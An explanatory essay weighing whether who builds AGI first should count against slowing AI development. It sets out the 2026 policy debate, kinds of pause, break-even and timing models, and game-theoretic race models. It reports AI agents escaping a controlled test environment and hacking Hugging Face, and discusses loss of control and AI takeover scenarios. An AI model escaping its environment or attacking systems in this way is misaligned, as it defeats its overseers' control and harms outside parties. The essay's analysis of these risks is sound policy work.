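# Does It Matter Who Builds AGI First When Deciding Whether to Slow AI Down?

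## What does it mean to ask who builds AGI first?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A handful of American and Chinese companies are trying to build it, and many people who work on it think the attempt would go better if it went more slowly. Some of them still oppose slowing down. They say worse developers would carry on, perhaps a less careful company or one that answers to a dictatorship. On this view, slowing down is a mistake if it lets the wrong developer build AGI first, even if delay is good in itself.

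People who argue this way can mean quite different things by "the wrong developer" and "delay". Most of these meanings came up in a public quarrel in September 2026.

### The exchange of September 2026

The quarrel had been building since July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. Pacing means continuing to develop those systems, but below maximum speed, so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The petition's central request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's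 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a general feeling among the people building AI that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

On September 8, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected an AI pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

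The most prominent call to slow down came four days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. His other reason was the Hugging Face attack, which had shown him what a badly behaved swarm of agents might do once it was more capable. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Training would continue under his three-step plan, but with enough time for companies to make their models safe and for outsiders to confirm it. The plan runs from evaluators inside each company to coordination with authoritarian governments.

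OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day and promised to let in outside evaluators too, as Wheatley reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed, and Brewster quoted his three-word response in the headline of *'Dario is right'* (2026).

President Trump told reporters on September 13 that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and told them to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down. A week later, the White House science chief, Michael Kratsios,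 made a similar point on Fox News. According to *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can just stop.

Bessent held that the country cannot pause because China will not, while Sacks and Kratsios held that any company may pause at any time. These positions are compatible only as long as few companies pause. If Anthropic alone stops, OpenAI and Google keep the United States ahead, but if all of them stop, Bessent's concern about China applies in full.

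Beijing also rejected Amodei's proposal, which asked Washington not to sell advanced chips to China. China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), and a foreign ministry spokesman accused it of "fear-mongering". Yet Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser, told Forlini for *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) that President Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models. China's rejection of Amodei's proposal is some evidence for Bessent's prediction, but because the proposal included chip controls, it doesn't settle how Beijing would answer an offer on equal terms. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met later that month,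 they agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### First at what?

OpenAI uses a slightly different definition of AGI: AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. By early September 2026, Axios noted, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly talking about its arrival. That same week, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. A system can do that and still be a poor manager or an unreliable lawyer, so the result alone does not meet either definition. But it does show that the threshold is so unclear that two companies might claim to have reached it months apart and both have a case.

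Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In American government statements the word can have a broader meaning, because the Trump administration now prefers it as a name for AI in general. For example, the administration's "superintelligence" dialogue with China includes how to test advanced models before release.

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of the next, usually measured in the months the follower needs to catch up. A country can lead in one area and trail in another. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* separates compute (the chips and computing time that train and run AI), the quality of the models, and their applications. It argues that America's advantage in compute carries over to its models, while China has its best chance in applications because it already outdoes America in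 most advanced manufacturing. The lead in models is the one that matters for who builds AGI first, but outsiders see it imperfectly because a developer's best model may be unreleased, as OpenAI's was in September.

Finally, the first developer is the company, state or coalition that first builds and controls AGI. A developer can build a system without fully controlling it. Garekar notes that in June 2026 the White House used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, because officials feared that users could get around the safeguards against hacking. During those weeks, Anthropic did not have final authority over its own models. An AI system could also escape everyone's control, including its builder's.

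### Which company, which country, how careful

In December 2026, the strongest released models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other American companies are trying to catch up, and the main Chinese developers are some months behind.

| Developer | Country | What controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | US | A public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of its board |
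| OpenAI (GPT) | US | A public benefit corporation whose board a nonprofit foundation appoints |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini) | US | Alphabet, a listed company in which the two founders hold about half the votes |
| xAI (Grok) | US | SpaceX, the rocket company that Musk controls |
| Meta | US | A listed company in which Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| Microsoft | US | A listed company with no controlling shareholder |
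| DeepSeek | China | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | China | Its founders and investors, Alibaba among them |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | A listed company. A partnership of senior managers nominates most of its directors |

None of these is a government agency, though each has a government that can interfere with it. "Who builds AGI first?" can therefore be a question about which company does, and so about its owners and board. It can also be about which country does, which is how Bessent treats it. He would presumably not mind much whether Anthropic or Google came first. Or it can be about how cautious the developer is, meaning how much speed and money it will give up for safety.

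Caution does not follow neatly from the other two. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". If he is right, the danger would be about the same whichever of them built AGI first. Caution also varies within a country. The heads of three American companies wanted to slow down, but President Trump did not. Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position.

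Caution is also hard to see from outside, though there are some signs of it. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic halted some of its training, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Zuckerberg, by contrast, disagreed with the call for pacing and was surprised to find the debate "so filled with doom", according to Semafor. But public statements are weak evidence of how a company will act. Only days before Altman promised to let outside evaluators in, Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

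### Four kinds of delay

Delay here means any deliberate postponement of AGI, from a slower pace to a complete halt. Whether a delay can change who is in the lead depends mostly on who takes part in it.

**A unilateral pause** is a halt by one company or country while its rivals continue, and it most directly threatens the leader's position. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead. If it stops completely, the follower catches up in eight months. If it slows to half the follower's speed, it loses half a month of lead every month, so the follower catches up in sixteen. In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months when the leader moves at a fraction *r* of the follower's speed.

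The leader may still finish first. Suppose AGI is six months of work beyond the leader's position, measured at the follower's speed. At half speed, the leader needs twelve months and the follower needs fourteen (eight to catch up to where the leader is now and six more), so the leader wins. If AGI is ten months of work away, the leader needs twenty months and the follower eighteen, so the follower wins. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of AI restraint between rival powers, states that a leader that advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research loses its place unless it finishes first. Even if the leader stays ahead, the slowdown leaves the follower a smaller gap to close later.

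The arithmetic treats the follower's speed as fixed, which may be too pessimistic about the leader's position. Followers learn from leaders, partly through distillation (training one model on another's outputs), so a leader that stops gives them less to copy. *America First* goes further and asks whether the United States could control the pace of AI development on its own, since in the essay's view no other country can produce a frontier model. It notes that the case for global coordination rests on the premise that China might otherwise overtake the United States.

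In a **conditional pause**, a developer stops, then starts again if its rivals have not also stopped by a set date. The deadline limits how much of its lead the developer can lose. A developer that is eight months ahead and waits three months is still five months ahead if its rivals don't stop. It falls behind only if the wait is longer than its lead, which could happen by accident because nobody measures leads precisely.

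**Joint pacing** means that several developers slow down together. Their order need not change if they all slow in proportion and keep their word, but developers outside the agreement gain on them. Meta would gain if Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI paced themselves without it, and China would gain if every American company joined and no Chinese one did. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent such a deal, and Amodei has asked Washington for a waiver.

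Under **a verified global halt**, everyone has to stop, with checks that they have. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a version called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, and inspectors count chips and audit data centers. While both sides comply, neither gains on the other. Cheating could still change who leads, and it gets easier with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* points out that compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret program starts, the less time it needs to reach the level at which AI was paused.

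The objection that "China would take the lead" is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone, and much weaker against a short, conditional one. If the halt includes China, the objection has to be about cheating instead.

### Three ways identity can matter

Even when a delay would change the leader, that is a cost only if the new leader is worse in some way that matters.

One way a worse leader could be more dangerous is that it might be more likely to lose control of its AI systems, so that they act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. A careful developer might test more, notice a warning and stop, where a careless one would carry on. How much this care helps depends on how much anyone knows about keeping control, and people building AI say they don't yet know enough. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,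 as writing that no lab had solved the problem well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI do what its makers intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said his company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a global halt because anyone who builds superintelligence too early, anywhere on earth, threatens everyone. If that is right, this danger depends little on who the builder is, and there is much less reason to worry about a worse leader.

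Who wins can also matter because of what the winner does with its power. Bessent and Amodei share this concern, and Amodei writes that if his side declined to build AI, the technology might end up in the hands of authoritarian powers. The fear is that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology superior enough to let it dominate all rivals, and that this would lead to lock-in, where a regime or a set of values becomes nearly impossible to reverse. The fear extends beyond China to American institutions. Zuckerberg's complaint was that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and the leading ones are American. All of this assumes that the winner stays in control of what it has built. A dictator who loses control of his AI can't use it any more than anyone else can, so the winner's intentions matter less the more likely it is that any developer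 would lose control.

The remaining way the leader matters is that its conduct can change what its rivals do before anyone has built AGI. Amodei calls the hopeful version a race to the top, in which a leading company's good safety practice pushes the others to match it. Altman gave a small example on the day the essay was published, when he promised to copy Anthropic's use of outside evaluators, though this is so far only a promise. The same essay had a different effect in Beijing, where Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted China's cooperation in pacing AI while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

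## How can a delay be valued when it may change the leader?

Anyone who opposes a delay because it might change the leader has to believe that the change would do more harm than the added safety would do good. A small calculation can compare the two, though its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

### The break-even condition

In a model with two developers, A builds AGI first with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Whichever developer is first causes a catastrophe, such as loss of control, with probability *rA* if it is A and *rB* if it is B. If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth *vA* or *vB*, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth 0. A careless developer has a high *r*, and one that would misuse its power has a low *v*.

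Without a delay, the expected value is

*p*·(1 − *rA*)·*vA* + (1 − *p*)·(1 − *rB*)·*vB*

A delay cuts each developer's risk by *D* and moves an amount of probability *s* from A to B. The expected value becomes

(*p* − *s*)·(1 − *rA* + *D*)·*vA* + (1 − *p* + *s*)·(1 − *rB* + *D*)·*vB*

Subtracting the first from the second shows that the delay pays if

*p*·*D*·*vA* + (1 − *p*)·*D*·*vB* > *s*·[(1 − *rA* + *D*)·*vA* − (1 − *rB* + *D*)·*vB*] + *c*

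where *c* is any direct cost of waiting, such as cures that arrive later. The left side is the gain in safety if the odds of winning stay as they were. The square bracket is how much worse it is for B to win than A, once the delay has made both safer.

Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning and B has a 10% chance. A's risk is 20% and B's is 30%, and a delay would cut both by 5 percentage points. A good outcome is worth 1 under A and 0.6 under B. The gain in safety is then 0.045 + 0.003 = 0.048. After the delay, the expected value is 0.85 if A wins and 0.45 if B wins, a difference of 0.40. Dividing 0.048 by 0.40 gives 0.12, so if waiting has no other downside, the delay is worthwhile unless it shifts more than 12 percentage points of probability to B, leaving A with less than a 78% chance of winning.

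| Change to the example | Gain in safety | Loss if B wins instead of A | Largest shift at which delay still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.40 | 12 points |
| B's good outcome is worth 0.9 | 0.0495 | 0.175 | 28 points |
| B's good outcome is worth 0 | 0.045 | 0.85 | 5 points |
| The delay cuts each risk by only 1 point | 0.0096 | 0.384 | 2.5 points |
| Both risks are 50% | 0.048 | 0.22 | 22 points |
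| Both risks are 95% | 0.048 | 0.04 | Any possible shift |

Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about delay because they value B's victory differently. A value of 0.9 may be about right if B is another American company with slightly worse owners, but even 0 may be too high if B would set up a permanent dictatorship. Someone who thinks such a dictatorship would be worse than extinction should use a negative number, and at −0.5 the limit is 3.5 points.

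The limit also depends heavily on how much the delay improves safety. If little safety work gets done during a pause and a worse rival is close behind, pausing is a bad choice even for someone very worried about AI.

The example assumes that the delay makes both developers equally safer, but B may learn nothing if A pauses alone. If only A's risk falls, the limit drops only slightly, from 12 points to a little over 10, because A will probably still win. The number of points that a pause of a given length would shift depends on how fast the lead would disappear. The example also assumes that competition doesn't affect the risks, although in some models it raises them.

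### If the worse developer is ahead

If B starts with the 90% chance instead, the safety gain falls to 0.032, because B will probably win and a good outcome under B is worth only 0.6. But if B is the one that slows down, A becomes more likely to win. A shift of 10 percentage points adds 0.04, which is more than the safety gain. This brings the total value of the delay to 0.072, so in this case the leader's identity is a reason to slow down.

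This holds only if the leader takes part. If A pauses alone while behind, only A becomes safer, and the gain is 0.005. Losing little more than one percentage point of probability cancels that gain.

Which developer is "B" depends on who is calculating. An official in Beijing who fears an American victory as much as Bessent fears a Chinese one could welcome an American pause both for the delay itself and for the chance that it changes the leader.

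### If every developer would probably fail

In the table's last row, both developers have a 95% chance of catastrophe. The delay still gains 0.048, but replacing A with B loses only 0.04, a tenth of the loss in the first example, because neither developer is likely to produce a good outcome. Even if the delay eliminated A's entire 90% chance of building AGI first, the loss would be 0.036, which is less than the gain.

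Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold a stronger version of this view. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they reject racing so that the good side leads. They argue that current methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Fixing that would normally take a lot of trial and error, and superintelligence leaves no room for error. They say that even the operators of the Chernobyl reactor had a well-understood machine and a safety manual, which AI engineers lack. They conclude that it doesn't matter whether the builders are good or bad people, because an AI doesn't automatically take on its builders' preferences.

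This conclusion requires that no developer, however careful, can make a superintelligence do what it intends. A high average risk is not enough. If A could reduce its risk to 50% while B's stayed at 95%, the limit would be about 10 points, lower than in the first example, because A's victory would be by far the best hope. The conclusion also doesn't follow for people who put the risk at 10 or 20%.

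The argument also supports a short pause less than the table suggests. Cutting a 95% risk by five points doubles the chance of survival, but Yudkowsky and Soares give little reason to think that a few months of work by today's engineers would do that. If a short pause doesn't reduce the risk, it gains only those months, whoever is in the lead. Their argument supports the long global ban they want much more strongly than it supports a leader slowing down for half a year.

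### What waiting costs

The examples so far have set *c*, the direct harm from waiting, at zero. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that it is large. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and aging. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

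His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People have on average 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching at once raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*)·1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, so any risk below 97% is acceptable. This threshold is high mainly because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same formula would allow a risk of up to 33%.

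Bostrom then lets safety work reduce the risk over time. People die at a yearly rate *m* = 1/40 before the launch and *n* = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk starts at *P* and falls at a continuous rate *k*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk it removes exceeds the loss from people who die before they can benefit. The best waiting time is

*T* = (1/*k*)·ln[*P*·(*m* + *k*)/(*m* − *n*)]

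or zero if that comes out negative. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, waiting at first removes about 2.1 points of risk a year and costs about 1.9% of the prize. The two are nearly equal, so the best wait is only eight months.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
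| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor hopeless. Very fast work is soon finished, and waiting is usually pointless if the work achieves nothing. The best wait also depends on other assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after AGI is also twice as good, the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

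To apply these figures to the break-even condition, suppose the five-point cut in risk takes a year. About 2.5% of people die in that year and miss the benefits, which subtracts roughly 0.02 on the scale used above. The limit in the first example then falls from 12 points to about 7. A delay of a month or two would barely change the limit.

### Whether to pause early or late

Bostrom's practical advice comes from a more elaborate model with two phases, the time until AGI exists and a deliberate pause before its release. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, and more slowly after that.

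Suppose AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause lasts about nine months, or 1.3 years if the risk starts at 50%. If the decision-maker can also speed up the first phase, the best plan in both cases is to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

All of this assumes a single decision-maker, so *s* is zero. Bostrom places the question of who leads outside the paper's scope, but it comes up again when he discusses how a pause might happen. He finds one kind of pause relatively attractive, in which the leader uses its time advantage over rivals for safety work instead of further capability gains. This needs no regulator, and it ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He adds that current leads are a small number of months, much shorter than a 1.3-year pause.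 Still, a leader with a four-month lead could get the most productive part of that pause. At his assumed rates, the first 3.6 months cut the risk by about 30%, for example from 20% to 14%.

Pausing late is not obviously right, though. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) values a month's pause by multiplying the danger still ahead by the fraction of it that a month of research would remove, then subtracting the danger of having the current model around for another month. Bostrom's basic model leaves out this last danger. An early pause usually does better on both counts, because more of the danger is still ahead and the current model is weaker.

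Gan's main scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and, if development continues at full speed, ends 18 months later with AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. The chance of catastrophe during that period is 75%. A 12-month pause at the start that moves computing power from capability research to safety cuts the risk to 15%. Starting the pause later is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned earlier becomes useless. In that case, the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

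The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Gan's "early" pause already comes when AI can do all of a software engineer's work. His model represents the rival only as a fixed 12-month limit on any delay. But in the break-even condition with *vB* at 0.6, a 60-point cut in risk would outweigh any change of leader if both developers got it. With a one-point cut, a 2.5-point rise in the probability that the leader changes was enough to make the delay a mistake. Gan stresses that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

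### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several of them would change the terms of the calculation:

- Work may move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, or into secret programs, which raises *s*.
- An exemption for national security may push AI into the military, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup. That lowers *v*, even if the same country stays ahead.
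- A pause that comes too early, or that produces paperwork instead of research, makes *D* small. It may also leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that progress afterwards is sudden and more dangerous. In that case *D* could be negative.

He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, or that enforcing one could require a totalitarian apparatus. He doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. They count most against pauses that governments impose and least against a leader using its own lead to slow down.

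### Who counts

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's standpoint because it leaves out future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Häggström adds that the model ignores what living people want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of being killed in an AI apocalypse in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

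Bostrom says his analysis supports no particular policy by itself. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

Bostrom answered similar criticism on the forum LessWrong, where he had also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, had written that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting standpoint is correct by itself, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and he wanted to see what it implies. He said that concern for children favors waiting, while concern for elderly parents favors haste. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had set aside. On consent, he said that one can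 study the trade-offs without settling who should decide, just as a patient can be told the odds before choosing surgery.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that the choice of standpoint settles the answer in advance, and that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they served existing citizens than all possible future people. Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but said this was very different from not caring about extinction.

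Habryka has the stronger argument here, because even a modest concern for later generations changes the result a great deal. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months. But if people alive today would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

Counting future generations does not settle the question of the leader. It makes the deaths during a delay small beside the loss of the whole future, which raises the limit in the first example from 7 points back towards 12. But it also makes a permanent dictatorship far worse than one that would end with its founder, so anyone who expects B to create a permanent one has to lower *vB*.

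## Does competition matter more than who is ahead?

The break-even condition treats each developer's risk as fixed, but developers choose how careful to be, and one with a rival close behind has a reason to be less careful. Several economists and philosophers have modelled that choice. In their models, the danger depends mainly on how many developers are racing, how badly they want to win and what they know about each other. It depends much less on who wins, though that is partly because most of the models make the developers nearly identical.

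### How a race makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

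A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards other teams. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The larger *μ* is, the more skill counts. Giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 0.5, a completely reckless team beats any completely careful one, but if *μ* is 10, recklessness seldom changes the result.

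The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its safety level alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e*·*s*, so it gains *ε*·*e*·*s*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

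*s* = *μ*/(*e*·*n*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, more teams and more enmity both make everyone less careful.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*e*·*n* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take more risk than strong ones. If every team knows all the capabilities, the strongest team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a large lead lets it be careful. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level more than Δ lower, and its AI would then be so dangerous that winning would be no better for it than losing.

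With *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because weak teams learn that they need to gamble and the leader learns when a rival is close. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

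### The cost of believing that the winner matters

Enmity is closely related to the value of B's victory in the break-even condition. If A thinks a good outcome under B is worth 0.6, A's enmity is 0.4. A low value makes a delay look worse and, if B feels the same way about A, also makes the race more dangerous. With two teams that know their own capabilities and *μ* = 2, increasing enmity from 0.4 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 16% to 33%.

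Teams that fear each other's victory take more risks, whether or not the fear is justified. An American and a Chinese official who each see the other side's victory as a catastrophe will both accept more risk, even if an outsider would think either victory much better than an AI disaster. If its rival really would be a terrible winner, a team may still be right to accept the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims, but none of these would be easy with a rival that a team has good reason to fear.

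*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence looks necessary only if the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But the prospect of that advantage would give rival states reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The AI would also have to improve extremely fast to provide such an advantage, and that is when its builders are most likely to lose control of it. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint if it could trust the others to hold back too. This assumes that governments are rational and well informed. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely may race anyway.

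The computer scientist Robin Young (2025) suggests in *Who's Driving?* that who controls AGI might matter less than how people handle the fight for control. Young compares the developers to passengers who crash a car by fighting over the steering wheel. A state could launch a pre-emptive strike merely because it thought a rival was making progress, long before anyone had built AGI. The fight for control is a real danger, but Young's model gives no reason to rank it above the danger of a bad winner. It contains no war or other catastrophe, only a steady loss to each player as its rivals become more capable. The model does give conditions for cooperation, including affordable inspections, credible punishments and large enough benefits from shared knowledge.

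### Racing for something not worth winning

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the only drawback of safety for a team is that it slows the team down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

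Whether a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI depends on how many firms there are. Above a critical number, the firm should expect AGI to do it more harm than good, yet it still races. A catastrophe would hurt the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

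Suppose any firm's AGI has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 1, and a 40% chance of turning out well, in which case the firm that built it gains 1. Building AGI is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to a firm. Letting a rival build it is worth −0.6, because the firm faces the same risk with no chance of the gain. The firm would be best off if nobody built AGI, but it would rather build AGI itself than let a rival do so. This could explain why the head of a company might sincerely ask for regulation while spending billions to build AGI first.

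Reducing the number of firms can help in this model. So can a credible commitment by one firm to go slowly, because its rivals then have less reason to hurry. UChicago Harris also describes a government project that puts safety first and leads private firms to be more cautious. A cap on chips, however, could backfire in a market with two or three developers. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also make it safer, because the firms spend some of those resources on safety.

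The finding that more firms are worse doesn't hold in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which two rivals can be the most dangerous number. Every player uses its own version of the technology, and a catastrophe happens if the least restrained version crosses an unknown threshold. A player who is more careful than the least careful one therefore makes nobody safer and is less likely to win. In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, and their level of recklessness depends only on the player who most wants to win. If even that player values victory less than it fears catastrophe, adding rivals to a two-player race reduces the danger, because a small loosening of restraint is less likely to decide the contest.

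Polborn illustrates the difference between players with Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project. When Compton heard that an atomic bomb might set off the atmosphere or the ocean, he at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity at all. A player like that would take no risk to win, but in the model his caution would achieve nothing if one of his rivals felt differently. If a small technical advantage is decisive enough, the players drop all restraint even though none of them cares much about winning.

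### When rivals slow down together

In the models so far, each developer chooses once. Real companies can watch one another and react, which makes cooperation possible. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would cooperate. In their model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed speed *g*, below 1. If the more advanced firm goes beyond that level, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good.

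A firm's own progress increases its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress reduces them at a lower rate *β*. What happens depends on the effective hazard *λ*, a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing together pays better than slowing down together, so the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.
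- Between these limits, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects of the other.

In one example between the limits, the leader slows to the safe pace and the follower races until it catches up. If the follower then slows down too, the leader does better than if it had raced from the start. If the follower keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start. The leader loses its lead in both cases, so it needs to be confident that the follower will slow down after catching up. If capabilities are already far beyond the safe level, the leader doesn't wait, because waiting would take too long.

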